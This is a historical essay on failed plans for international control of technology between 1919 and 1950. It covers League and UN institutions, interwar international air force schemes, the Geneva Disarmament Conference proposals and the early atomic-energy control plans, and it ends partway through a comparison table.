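# The Atomic Development Authority and Other Failed Plans for International Control of Technology

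## What did "international control" of a technology mean between 1919 and 1950?

From the 1920s to the late 1940s, governments, scientists and campaigners used "international control" to mean placing a dangerous technology under binding international rules or under an international body. They applied the phrase first to aircraft and then, from 1944, to atomic energy, although atomic proposals became widespread only after the world learned of the bomb in August 1945. Most of them meant more by it than a promise not to use a weapon. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes the boldest of the aviation proposals, many of which appeared around the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932. States would keep only light aircraft and hand their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, which would use them to run an air force and an airline. The atomic counterpart was the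 Atomic Development Authority (ADA), proposed in 1946, an international body that would have owned or managed the world's uranium and dangerous atomic plants.

None of these plans came into force. Neither the League nor the United Nations ever had an air force, and the ADA never came into existence. But governments took the ideas seriously for a time. France and Spain were among those that submitted aviation plans at Geneva, according to *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009). The United States made a revised version of the ADA plan its official policy.

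### Four forms of control

The plans drew on four devices, which are easiest to tell apart by what a state would have had to give up.

Under a ban, a state gives up either a use of a technology or the technology itself. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans only the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Because it belonged to the laws of war, it did not stop states from acquiring or stockpiling them (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). In June 1946 the Soviet Union proposed a stricter ban, on possessing atomic bombs, which would have required states to destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

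Under inspection, countries keep the technology but must let outsiders in to check on it. Vannevar Bush, who headed the American wartime research office, proposed a United Nations inspection system for atomic energy in November 1945.

International ownership takes the mines, plants or aircraft away from states and firms altogether. The Atomic Development Authority (ADA) is the most complete example. Under that plan, a government that opened its own uranium mine would have broken the rules, regardless of what it planned to do with the ore.

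An international armed force requires states to give up command of some or all of their weapons. In 1927 the psychologist William McDougall suggested that nations disband their air forces and replace them with a small international one, stationed at a few well-chosen centres, to enforce the law among them. Holman distinguishes such schemes from ordinary collective security, in which each state keeps command of the forces it lends. Contemporaries used the word "internationalisation" for the transfer of either ownership or command to an international body.

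Few plans relied on a single method of control, because each method has a weakness. A ban alone leaves each state unsure whether its rivals are complying. Inspectors reduce that uncertainty, but they can only report violations. An international body that owns mines and plants still needs inspectors to look for secret ones, and it needs someone to act if a government seizes those it runs. Every plan therefore raised the question of who would enforce it, and the answer depended on the international organisations of the day.

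### The League of Nations

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations in 1919 to keep the peace. Its constitution, the Covenant, was part of the Treaty of Versailles. The League had an Assembly of all members, a smaller Council built around the main Allied powers, and a secretariat in Geneva. Under Article 5 of the Covenant, most decisions required the agreement of every member present, so almost any of them could block a decision.

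Members of the League of Nations accepted in Article 8 of its Covenant that peace required cutting national armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety". They also promised to exchange "full and frank information" about their military programmes and industries they could adapt to war. But the League's Council could only draw up plans for governments to consider, and the Covenant gave no right of inspection.

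The League's means of enforcement were also weak. Article 16 of the Covenant required members to cut off trade and finance immediately with any member that went to war in breach of its undertakings. For military action, it required only that the Council "recommend" what forces each government should contribute. Holman reports that delegates at the Paris peace talks had discussed giving the League its own military arm, but nothing came of it. Members never took the voluntary joint military action that the Covenant provided for.

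The United States also never joined the League. Facing History's *The League of Nations* recounts that Americans determined to stay out of foreign wars prevailed over President Woodrow Wilson, and the country did not ratify the treaty. Anyone designing a League air force had to account for a great power that the League's rules did not bind.

### The Security Council and the veto

The United Nations Charter, signed in San Francisco in June 1945, gave the Security Council much stronger powers. The Council can order economic sanctions and, if those prove inadequate, take action by air, sea or land. All members agree to carry out its decisions. But it has no troops of its own. Article 43 leaves members to supply forces through special agreements, which were still to be negotiated in 1945, and Article 45 requires them to hold national air-force contingents "immediately available" for joint action.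 Article 45 is a remnant of the interwar idea of an international air force. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) traces it to the blueprint for the United Nations that the wartime Allies drafted at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944.

Five states hold permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. In 1946 the Council had six other members, and a decision needed seven of the eleven votes. In 1965 the United Nations enlarged it to fifteen members and raised the threshold to nine votes. The United Nations' *Voting System* page explains that a permanent member can veto any resolution that is not about procedure by voting "no", but that abstaining does not block it.

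A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. It may still vote on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself. Whether permanent members should keep that veto when accused of violating an atomic treaty became one of the main quarrels of 1946.

The Charter also predates the bomb. Its drafters signed it a few weeks before the first atomic test of July 1945, and it does not mention atomic weapons. To deal with these weapons, the General Assembly, in which every member has a seat, created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946. Forty-seven members voted in favour and none against, while four did not vote.

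The commission consisted of every state on the Security Council, plus Canada. Its terms of reference, in the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, covered the exchange of basic science, control to ensure peaceful use, the removal of atomic weapons from national armaments, and safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". It could only make recommendations, and on security matters it answered to the Security Council, where any of five states could veto its plans.

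### Uranium, plutonium and the road to a bomb

Atomic energy comes from the nucleus at the centre of an atom, whereas burning coal releases energy by rearranging the outer electrons. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, strikes the nucleus of certain very heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons. This process is called fission. If enough of the new neutrons split other nuclei, fission continues in a chain reaction. Material that can sustain a chain reaction is called fissionable. In a bomb, the reaction runs through the material in a tiny fraction of a second, while in a reactor the operators hold it steady and draw off the heat.

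Five consultants to the US State Department gave the plainest contemporary account of what this meant for control in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They explained that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium, another heavy metal, can also yield atomic explosive, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process.

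Uranium straight from the ground will not make a bomb. It is a mixture of isotopes, versions of the same element with slightly different weights. The isotope that bomb-makers want, uranium-235, is a small part of the mixture, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Bomb-makers can get the material they need from natural uranium in two ways.

- **Enrichment** raises the share of uranium-235. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by their small difference in weight. The American plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and consumed huge amounts of electricity.
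- **A reactor**, or "pile" in the language of the time, makes plutonium. Some of the neutrons inside it convert uranium-238 into this new element, which also sustains a chain reaction, and a chemical plant then separates it from the used uranium. The United States did this at Hanford, in Washington State.

Planners focused on controlling the material because the knowledge was already spreading. Barnard and colleagues noted that competent scientists throughout the world knew the principal findings behind the bomb. Ore and industrial plant were much harder to obtain. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) names Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia as two of the few sources then known to yield uranium good enough for weapons work. A body that held the mines, enrichment plants and reactors would control every known route to a bomb.

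It would also affect every way of producing atomic electricity, because plutonium and uranium-235 can fuel a power station as well as a weapon. A power reactor can run on uranium with a lower concentration of uranium-235 than a bomb needs, but a plant that produces the lower concentration can go on to produce the higher one. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium also makes plutonium as it operates. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada acknowledged this overlap in their Agreed Declaration of 15 November 1945, which states that military use depends "in large part, upon the same methods and processes" as industrial use (Truman Library, 1945).

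### Too useful to ban

Aviation had presented the same difficulty twenty years earlier. It was called convertibility, the ease with which an airliner could become a bomber. P.R.C. Groves, a retired British brigadier-general, thought this an advantage, and in 1922 he urged the government to subsidise civil aviation in peacetime so that it could form the basis of a huge bomber fleet in war. He also popularised the theory of the knock-out blow, a sudden bombing attack that would end a war in days or weeks.

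Because civil aircraft could be converted to military use, abolishing air forces would not be enough to disarm. The country with the most airliners would become the strongest air power. Yet few people wanted to give up air travel and air mail. In a speech to Parliament in November 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin therefore spoke favourably, though without much hope, of both abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. A press cable, Papers Past's *Regulation of Aviation*, reports that Anthony Eden argued at Geneva the following February that control of civil flying would make it possible to abolish air armaments. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable.

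Holman shows that many internationalists also wanted to keep the aeroplane because they believed its speed and striking power could preserve peace if the right authority commanded it. They therefore wanted to take bombers away from states and put them under such an authority.

Banning aircraft would have closed an existing industry, but the benefits of atomic energy were still mostly forecasts. A panel of leading physicists, including Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, had told the US War Department that demonstration power units could be running within a few years. They expected atomic energy to benefit research more than power generation, and hoped it would lead to treatments for cancer. Some people had proposed suppressing the whole subject and outlawing further research. Barnard and colleagues rejected this, partly because of the expected benefits and partly because they thought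 nobody could enforce it. Zaidi and Dafoe find the same reasoning in many of the proposals of the 1940s, although they note that the economic value of atomic energy was unclear at the time.

That left inspection as the obvious compromise, and the consultants began by trying to design an inspection system. They turned to international ownership because they decided that inspection alone would not be a sufficient safeguard. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium, if run by a national government, would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual people as well as accounts and instruments. Even then, the inspectors would be trying to judge the purpose of work that looks much the same whether it leads to a power station or a weapon.

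### Chronology, 1919–1949

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | The League of Nations takes shape at Paris without forces of its own | Holman |
| 1922 | Groves popularises the knock-out blow; Lord Robert Cecil proposes that League members earmark aircraft for use against an aggressor | Holman |
| June 1925 | States sign the Geneva Protocol against chemical and bacteriological warfare | Zanders |
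| 1927 | McDougall publishes perhaps the first full proposal for an international air force | Holman |
| 1932–33 | Governments submit plans for international control of aviation to the Geneva Disarmament Conference | Holman |
| 1944 | The Dumbarton Oaks blueprint for the United Nations includes an international air force | *Technological Internationalism and World Order* |
| June 1945 | Governments sign the United Nations Charter | Zaidi and Dafoe |
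| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada call for a UN commission on atomic energy | Truman Library |
| January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC | UN General Assembly |
| March 1946 | The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposes the ADA | Barnard and colleagues |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC; Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet one | Zaidi and Dafoe |
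| December 1946 | The UNAEC votes on the Baruch Plan: ten in favour, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining | Zaidi and Dafoe |
| April 1947 | The UN's Military Staff Committee reports on principles for the forces that members would supply | United Nations' *Article 43* |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | Zaidi and Dafoe |

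## How would an international air force have worked?

British writers published many plans for an international air force between the two world wars. In most of the plans from the 1930s, states would disband their national air forces, and the League of Nations would station its own squadrons at bases abroad to stop any country that tried to bomb another. The planners disagreed about much of the rest, including whether the League's aircraft should carry bombs.

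### The knock-out blow

Groves described the next war in a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922. Each side, he wrote, would immediately attack the other's dockyards, arsenals, munitions factories and great cities with thousands of bombers carrying explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. People who accepted this theory of the knock-out blow feared that British casualties could run into millions. Holman explains that the theory made the League look out of date because diplomats worked too slowly to stop such an attack, so only a standing force that was ready to fly could protect the victim.

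Stanley Baldwin gave the theory its slogan in November 1932, when he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In the full speech, which Airminded (2007) transcribes from *The Times*, he argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a single town would have to search from ten to hundreds of cubic miles of air, sometimes in cloud. He thought treaties against bombing would not help, because governments fighting for survival would break them. He recalled how quickly Britain had taken up gas in the First World War after the outcry over its first use.

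For this reason he favoured abolishing air forces and controlling civil aviation, but he complained that nobody knew quite what "international control" meant. A week later, according to Hansard (1933), the government proposed examining whether such control was practicable.

Some people doubted the theory. A reviewer in The Spectator (1935) asked for proof that the bomber would always get through, and pointed to 1918, when London's anti-aircraft defences improved so much that the Germans gave up their raids. Still, both left and right widely accepted the theory, and it shaped every plan described below.

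### From borrowed squadrons to a world police

Lord Robert Cecil's 1922 proposal required the least of governments. Each League member would earmark aircraft to crush anyone who launched a sudden air attack, but the squadrons would remain national forces. Groves called it the most promising suggestion any League member had yet made. In 1927 Philip Noel Baker, then a professor of international relations in London, proposed adding skeleton bases and depots in threatened countries for foreign squadrons coming to help.

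William McDougall thought forces lent by national governments were worthless. He sketched an alternative in an appendix to a 1924 book, as Airminded's *The international air force and the Inner Government of the World* notes, and developed it in *The Conquest of War* (1927). He argued that a government might promise to lend its forces, but its people could refuse to let them go. The threat of a general strike had already stopped Britain from helping Poland against the Bolsheviks. A standing international army would avoid that problem, but it would need a million or two men and would itself be a danger. An air force could be small, with crews from every nation, and it could not occupy territory or operate for long without civilian suppliers.

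McDougall wanted to put this force under the international court. A League member would be safe from attack until its opponent had stated a case and waited, perhaps for three months, while the court investigated. If either side attacked during that time, the force would first make a show of strength, then drop a few bombs on military depots, then destroy government buildings and, as a last resort, the capital city. States could keep their armies and navies, but McDougall expected them to abandon these once they felt safe.

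Confidence in aircraft as a police weapon came partly from their use in the British Empire. *Controlling Scientific War* (Zaidi, 2021) shows that aircraft had apparently succeeded in controlling vast imperial territories cheaply, and that internationalists came to see them as the only weapon that could give an international organisation the power to enforce its decisions.

David Davies, a wealthy Welsh philanthropist and former Liberal MP, proposed a larger scheme in his 1930 book *The Problem of the Twentieth Century*, with a tribunal, a police force and an executive to direct it. Lawry (2022), in *Solving the 'Problem' of the Twentieth Century*, explains that the tribunal would hear claims from states that wanted to change their borders. A force that only defended existing borders would have left countries with grievances no peaceful way to settle them. Davies considered both a force made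 up of national quotas and a permanently mobilised one, then combined them in a permanent rapid-reaction force that national units would reinforce. A "high constable" would command it from a headquarters in Palestine. Lawry finds it hard to see how storing an arsenal there could have avoided disaster.

Davies laid down five principles for the force:

1. It must be stronger, in numbers and weapons, than any possible enemy, including states outside the League such as the United States and the Soviet Union.
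2. It must have no power to intervene in the domestic affairs of League members.
3. It must protect only the members that contribute to it, so that none can shelter behind it for free.
4. It must have a single command, under the League.
5. It must include land, sea and air forces, so that no country gives up a large navy while another keeps a large army.

In 1930 Davies did not think aircraft were ready to carry the main burden, but by 1934 he wrote that a nation with mastery of the air could easily annihilate a hostile population. The New Commonwealth Society, which he founded in 1932 to campaign for his ideas, devoted almost all its publications to the air force. It recruited influential people rather than trying to become a mass movement. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* puts its membership at 1,772 in 1936, but within a year of its first dinner in November 1934 its parliamentary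 group had 82 members. Winston Churchill became president of its British section in 1936, although the historian Michael Pugh found little evidence that he saw the post as more than a platform for urging war preparations.

### Noel Baker's air police

In 1934 Noel Baker published what Holman judges to be the most influential scheme. It appeared in *Challenge to Death*, a book of essays against war. The Spectator's *A Symposium Against War* (1934) lists Vera Brittain, J.B. Priestley and Rebecca West among the other contributors. By then Noel Baker had dropped the idea of national contingents. Instead, the League would recruit, equip and pay a single corps, which would owe allegiance only to the League and at first operate only in Europe.

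Recruits would come from all over Europe, probably by quota, and high salaries and pensions would attract good candidates. The chief of staff would come from a smaller nation such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because no major power would trust an officer from one of its rivals. Bases would also be in smaller countries, so that no powerful government could seize the League's aircraft and use them against a neighbour. Noel Baker suggested Sweden, Spain and Greece, and perhaps Austria and Switzerland. The bases would have underground hangars that could withstand bombs and gas, large reserves of fuel and ammunition, and their own anti-aircraft guns. The League would buy aircraft from countries around the world, so that an aggressor could not destroy all its suppliers.

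He thought 1,000 aircraft would be enough to start with. They would cost at most £20,000 each a year, or £20 million in total, which was a fifth of what European countries were spending on their air forces. Members would split the cost using the formula that set their contributions to the League's budget.

In peacetime, detachments at aerodromes across Europe would watch for signs that someone was arming civil aircraft. In a crisis, the force would monitor troop movements, fly in observers and negotiators, or enforce a demilitarised zone. If war came, it would shoot down the attacker's aircraft and destroy the aerodromes they flew from. Noel Baker considered attacks on aerodromes its strongest weapon. He wanted the force to have fighters (then called interceptors) but no bombers, because bombing cities would only embitter the aggressor's people.

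Noel Baker believed that national fighter defences could not stop bombers, but he expected the League's fighters to face much weaker opponents. Once states had scrapped their military aircraft, an aggressor would have only converted airliners, which would be slower, less agile and badly armed.

Noel Baker allowed one exception to the rule against bombing cities. If an aggressor ignored every warning and kept bombing, the League would mobilise other countries' airliners, escorted by the air police, to bomb the aggressor's cities until it stopped. He called this a desperate last resort. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* identifies it as an inconsistency in the whole idea, since the final threat was still a reprisal against civilians.

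The staffing plan raised another doubt. *Winged Keepers of the Peace*, a 1935 review in The Spectator of a different air police scheme, pointed out that the first crews would have to come from the participating nations' own personnel. In 1937 Aldous Huxley thought it inconceivable that French and Germans, or Americans and Japanese, would serve together in such a force. Some planners preferred separate national contingents, which took less sovereignty from states and so seemed politically feasible, but most thought only mixed units would develop international loyalty.

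### Why the plans had to include airlines

Noel Baker's fighters could win only if airliners made poor warplanes, and McDougall had relied on the same assumption. He had at first wanted to suppress all commercial flying, because it seemed possible to arm an airliner almost instantly. By 1927 experts had assured him that nobody could convert a commercial aeroplane that barely reached 100 miles an hour into a fighter that flew at more than 200. He therefore proposed that League members limit all commercial aircraft to 100 miles an hour. The limit would have kept the police faster than any commercial aircraft they had to chase, but a slow airliner could still have bombed a city before they arrived.

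Convertibility also meant that states could not deal with air forces and airlines one at a time. Helena Swanwick, a pacifist who had led the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, explained why in *Frankenstein and His Monster* (1934). If states abolished only their air forces, they could still convert their airliners to military use. But countries without air forces would never agree to merge only the airlines, because that would put them in even more danger. She concluded that states had to do both together, step by step.

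The fullest plan for the airlines came from a committee whose secretary, the journalist Jonathan Griffin, published it in his 1935 book *Britain's Air Policy*. The transport ministers of the countries in the disarmament agreement would form an International Directorate of Aviation. Under it, a corporation called World Airways would own all civil aircraft, aerodromes and spare parts. It would run the main routes and could license private companies to manage minor ones. Governments could not subsidise any other airline, which would end the practice of paying for airliners in peacetime as a reserve of bombers.

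No country could supply more than 10 per cent of the staff. The public would buy shares at post offices, and the corporation could not insure its aircraft or aerodromes against war damage. Shareholders would therefore lose money in a war anywhere, and the committee hoped this would give them a reason to oppose wars that did not involve their own country.

World Airways could withdraw its aircraft from any country involved in a crisis. In wartime, a two-thirds majority of the signatories could order the use of the world's airliners against an aggressor. This majority would include the members of the League Council but exclude the countries at war. An accused state could not veto the decision, although it might have been able to under the League's rule of unanimity.

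Griffin thought that the more completely states internationalised their airlines, the less they would need an international air force. Most planners wanted both, because shares and staff quotas could not stop a government from sending soldiers to seize the airliners on its own soil, and an air force would guard against that. The campaign continued after the Geneva talks of 1932–34. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1937) records a petition asking Parliament to reopen the discussions and prepare for international ownership of civil aviation.

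### How many aircraft?

A thousand aircraft would have been enough only if Europe's powers had disarmed. By 1937 it was clear that neither Germany nor Italy would join an international air force. L.E.O. Charlton, a retired air commodore and a socialist, therefore proposed in *The Menace of the Clouds* that the force should be a third stronger than the largest remaining national air force. He estimated that this would take some 3,000 aircraft, which implies that the largest national force had about 2,250. At Noel Baker's £20,000 per aircraft, the international force would have cost £60 million a year, shared among fewer countries.

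Charlton's rule also made the size of the League's force depend on states outside the League, since the League would have to build four aircraft for every three built by the strongest of them. McDougall had accepted in 1927 that the force would have to overwhelm the air forces of any powers outside the League, but he expected membership to become so valuable that none would stay out for long.

Swanwick argued that a plan that included a League air force would keep out the United States and the Soviet Union, because both objected to military sanctions, and that Japan would then stay out too. Starting with Europe would not avoid the problem, because a European power with possessions in Asia could not give up its air force unless Japan did, and Japan would not unless the United States did.

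If some countries had stayed out, the force might also have had to fight modern air forces, and interceptors that could defeat converted airliners might have had little chance against them. Charlton imagined an "International Strategic Reserve" responding to an Italian attack on Egypt by bombing Italy's ports and dams until civilians panicked and the war ended. Philip Mumford, another former RAF officer, accepted attacks on military targets but ruled out attacks on civilians. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Zaidi (2021) finds that internationalists more broadly became more willing to use bombing to support the League in the mid-1930s, as they faced the fascist threat. He also argues that these plans grew out of British enthusiasm for aviation as well as fear of the bomber.

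### Objections and replies

J.M. Spaight, a lawyer and Air Ministry official, objected that the League would have to become a superstate, with at least Europe federated, before it could have an air force. Someone would have to decide when the force went to war, and he believed no nation would give the League that power. Governments had already let two weaker schemes fail: the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 and the Geneva Protocol of 1924, a security pact separate from the gas protocol of 1925.

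Davies replied that states had already given up the right to go to war, except under certain conditions, when they signed the Covenant. This does not answer Spaight, because states had kept the right to decide whether to fight for anyone else. McDougall gave a better reply, calling the superstate a "bogey" and saying that nations would give up only the freedom to attack one another, much as citizens give up duelling. But his court would have had the authority to bomb a capital city. Lawry concludes that Davies's scheme would have produced a world state, with countries sovereign only in their internal affairs. Some supporters, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted a world government anyway. Spaight was right about how much power states would have had to transfer, even if they did not have to federate fully first.

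Swanwick objected to the use of force itself. She argued that a knock-out blow would probably come without warning, so an international force could do little except devastate the attacker's country afterwards. The threat of sanctions might even cause a war, if a state that expected to lose its case struck before the ruling. In *Pooled Security* (1934) she added that comparing an international force to police was misleading. A judge in a national court has no stake in what follows from the verdict, whereas governments judging another government would think about their own alliances and what they would lose by acting. She pointed out that the League had taken no such action when Italy bombarded Corfu or France occupied the Ruhr.

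The writer Norman Angell answered that people insisted on armed defence, so it was better for states to pool their forces than for each to use its own. Swanwick thought the great powers would use the pooled force for their own ends. She made a partial exception for the interceptor force that Noel Baker had described in a speech at Brussels that February, and said one might justly call it a police force. Her praise is harder to apply to the version in *Challenge to Death*, which allowed the League to bomb cities as a last resort.

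Two critics on the left asked whom the force would serve. Tom Wintringham, a communist journalist, said that only people in comfortable suburbs assumed that police were benevolent, and that workers knew better. H.N. Brailsford, a socialist, supported an international force in principle, but only under a world federation of socialist states. He thought that under the existing League it would create "a stifling international despotism". Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, gave them some reason to worry when he suggested that the force could also police restless frontier regions from the air, as the RAF then did in Iraq. McDougall had argued that crews of many nationalities, scattered among distant bases, could not seize power for themselves. His argument addressed the fear of mutiny, but not what the League's leading members might order the crews to do.

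On the right, the Air League, a British lobby for air power, complained that the proposed police would be a "plain military force". It also argued that the force was unnecessary because the Covenant already allowed military sanctions. Davies pointed to Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931, which the League of Nations had failed to stop.

George Orwell raised the most practical difficulty in 1941, when he reviewed H.G. Wells's latest call for world control of the air. Sensible people had agreed with Wells for decades, Orwell wrote, but none of the five great military powers would think of submitting to such control. Davies's answer, as Lawry reconstructs it, was that the force would be so powerful that states would feel compelled to join. That might have brought in the last few states, but it could not explain why the first great powers would give up their own air forces to create the international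 one. Charlton had already lost hope of creating the force in time. Shortly after the Munich agreement of 1938, he estimated that it might need five to seven years to become efficient, and he called for faster national rearmament.

### What the Second World War showed

The war confirmed that air power mattered, but not that it could win a war alone in days or weeks. Months of German bombing in 1940 and 1941 did not make Britain surrender, and the Allies needed armies to defeat Germany. This undermined the schemes of McDougall and Charlton, which assumed that a threat to a capital city, or a few days of bombing, would make an aggressor give in. Even airmen drew this lesson, and when Donald Bennett, who had commanded the RAF's elite pathfinder squadrons, proposed an "International Law Force" early in 1945, he gave aircraft no special place in it.

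By 1944 Spaight, by contrast, had come to call the bomber the ideal weapon for smothering aggression, and he hoped the wartime alliance would stay armed and become the basis of a new international society. The alliance seemed to provide what Orwell had found missing, a group of great powers already fighting together, and the planned United Nations air contingents depended on it. Then German V-weapons and the atomic bomb revived the fear of a knock-out blow, but also raised doubts about whether an international air force could stop a war without unacceptable destruction.

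## Why did the Geneva Disarmament Conference not bring aircraft under international control?

While British campaigners were publishing their plans for an air police, governments were negotiating over aircraft in Geneva. The League's Disarmament Conference opened there on 2 February 1932 with delegates from about sixty states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which belonged to the League. Its main committee, the General Commission, met for the last time in June 1934 without having agreed on a treaty.

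A preparatory commission had drafted a treaty in 1930, with blanks for the number of soldiers, ships and aircraft each state could keep. The blanks were hard to fill because the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, and Germany now demanded the same rules for everyone. France would not give up weapons until other countries guaranteed its security. Scovill's 1972 thesis, *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, which is based on British Cabinet papers, traces the later deadlock to these two demands, which Germany and France made in the opening weeks of the conference.

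### The Tardieu Plan

On 5 February, before the general debate had begun, the French war minister André Tardieu surprised the delegates with a plan of his own. The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) gives the text. It divides military aircraft into three classes by unladen weight, with the limits left blank for experts to settle:

- **The heaviest aircraft** would go to the League, which would decide where to station them and organise their command.
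- **Medium aircraft** would stay with states that promised to lend them to the League for joint action against an aggressor. The League would inspect them permanently.
- **The lightest aircraft** would remain under national command in all circumstances.

France proposed that large airliners belong to an international transport service under the League, which could requisition them at any time. Governments would promise not to seize them. National aircraft industries would share the orders for new planes, and a state could have a special line to its colonies if it paid for it. France called this arrangement "the necessary condition" of its other air proposals.

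Noel Baker later wanted to give the League fighters but no bombers. Tardieu would have given it the biggest bombers in the world, while national contingents would have supplied the fighters in its police force. His plan also made a large exception for any country that suffered unlawful bombing, which could immediately use all its aircraft, including those it had promised to the League, as long as it notified the League.

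France also set political conditions. It wanted compulsory arbitration of disputes, a definition of aggression, guarantees that whoever controlled the international force would decide quickly, and international supervision of arms agreements. No state would have to carry out its promises until every party had ratified the treaty.

Only Poland, Belgium and the Little Entente (Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia) supported the French plan, according to Scovill. In London, The Spectator (1932) objected that it would create an armed super-state, and doubted that France wanted to give up so much sovereignty. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* lends some weight to this doubt, finding that French Foreign Ministry documents support the claim of A.C. Temperley, a British military adviser at Geneva, that the plan's designers "did not mean to disarm at all". They may still have been sincere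 about security, since France kept asking for guarantees long after Tardieu left office.

### The Air Commission

Other governments proposed very different ideas. According to Scovill, Germany and five other states wanted to abolish military aviation, ten states wanted some limit on bombers, and the United States and seven others wanted rules to protect civilians. The Soviet Union proposed total disarmament, which only Persia and Turkey accepted. On 25 February the conference set up specialist commissions, including an Air Commission, to sort through the proposals.

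The Air Commission soon got stuck. In mid-March it decided that it could not study the internationalisation of civil aviation until the General Commission had accepted the principle. The General Commission sent the question back without deciding it and adjourned for Easter.

In April the conference asked the commissions to identify the weapons that were "most specially offensive", most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians, so that states could ban or internationalise them (Hansard, 1932). German delegates argued that all military aircraft belonged on the list, because the Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany's as aggressive weapons. The commission rejected their motion by 22 votes to 7 (Wanganui Chronicle, *Air Armaments*, 1932). It then resolved that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent, which did not help the conference choose which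 to ban.

That October, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga explained in his *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) that a subcommittee had drafted rules on civil aircraft, their crews, subsidies and publicity. It had not yet dealt with supervision or with the international regime for the aircraft that states most feared.

### The Hoover plan and the July resolution

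On 22 June 1932 the American delegate Hugh Gibson presented a simpler plan from President Herbert Hoover. All states would scrap their bombers, give up bombing from the air, and cut their armies by a third, not counting the troops they needed to keep order at home. Hoover proposed no international force, and the plan's section on air forces did not mention airliners. The White House (1932) stressed that the United States would act only if all the other governments accepted.

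Germany and the Soviet Union welcomed the plan, while France and Japan strongly objected. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, praised its boldness but pointed out that any aeroplane, even a civil one, might carry bombs. On 7 July, Baldwin presented Britain's own proposals to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1932). Britain would accept caps on the weight and number of military aircraft, and a ban on bombing "save within the limits" set by a future convention. Baldwin added that Britain relied more than any other power on aircraft to "police and control undeveloped regions". The Spectator's *The Limitation of Air Warfare* (1932) called this policy ambiguous, because the government said it would go to any length to protect civilians but would not agree to abolish bombers.

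Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia then drafted a compromise, which the General Commission adopted on 23 July. It prohibited air attacks on civilians absolutely. The parties would abolish all bombing among themselves, but only once they had agreed on how to make the ban effective. They would have to limit military aircraft by number and type and regulate civil aircraft, placing any civil aircraft that exceeded the limits under an international regime. Gibson (1932) told the delegates that he would have preferred something closer to the details of Hoover's plan, but that this was the most they could then agree on.

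De Madariaga thought the protection of civilians would remain "purely theoretical" unless states abolished bombing or confined it to military targets. Germany rejected the resolution because it did not recognise Germany's equal rights, and stayed away when the conference resumed in the autumn. Germany agreed to return in December, after Britain, France and Italy had accepted equality in principle.

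### The British draft convention

On 16 March 1933 the British delegation submitted a complete draft treaty, which Anthony Eden and several officials had written to save the conference from collapse. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933) allowed Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States to keep 500 military aeroplanes each, plus a reserve of up to a quarter of that number. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and Spain could each keep 200, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Romania 150. Military aeroplanes other than troop carriers and flying boats could weigh no more than three tons unladen.

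States would have had five years to make these cuts. Meanwhile a Permanent Disarmament Commission, with one member from each government, would work out how to abolish military aircraft, provided it could find an effective way to supervise civil ones. If it could not, it would set the minimum number of military aircraft each country needed. A two-thirds majority of the Commission could order an investigation inside any country, so an accused state could not block one alone.

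The draft left airliners under national control. Governments would promise not to design them for war, and would register them with the League and let its inspectors examine them. If an inspector found a violation, the government would have to suspend the aircraft's licence while the League investigated further.

The draft's table of aircraft did not list Germany. Unlisted countries had to stay at their level of 1 January 1933, when Germany had no lawful air force. The draft therefore allowed Germany as many soldiers at home as France, 200,000 each, but no military aeroplanes. France and the five states that had backed the Tardieu Plan could have kept 1,400 aeroplanes between them.

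Article 34 would have abolished bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". The ban had no expiry date, so it would have outlasted the other air limits, and a state could not suspend it even in war. But the police exception caused an uproar when the General Commission debated it in May. The press report *To Abolish Bombing* describes delegates asking why remote regions could be bombed when places nearer a capital could not. Wellington Koo of China recalled what his country had suffered from foreign air raids. The American delegate insisted that the ban be "absolute, unqualified and universal".

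| Proposal | What it banned | What it pooled | Who would command | Civil aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tardieu Plan, February 1932 | Most bombing beyond a set distance from the front | The heaviest military aircraft; medium ones on call | The League for the heaviest; states for the rest, except in joint action | Large airliners in a League transport service |
| Hoover plan, June 1932 | All bombers and all bombing | Nothing | States | No provision |
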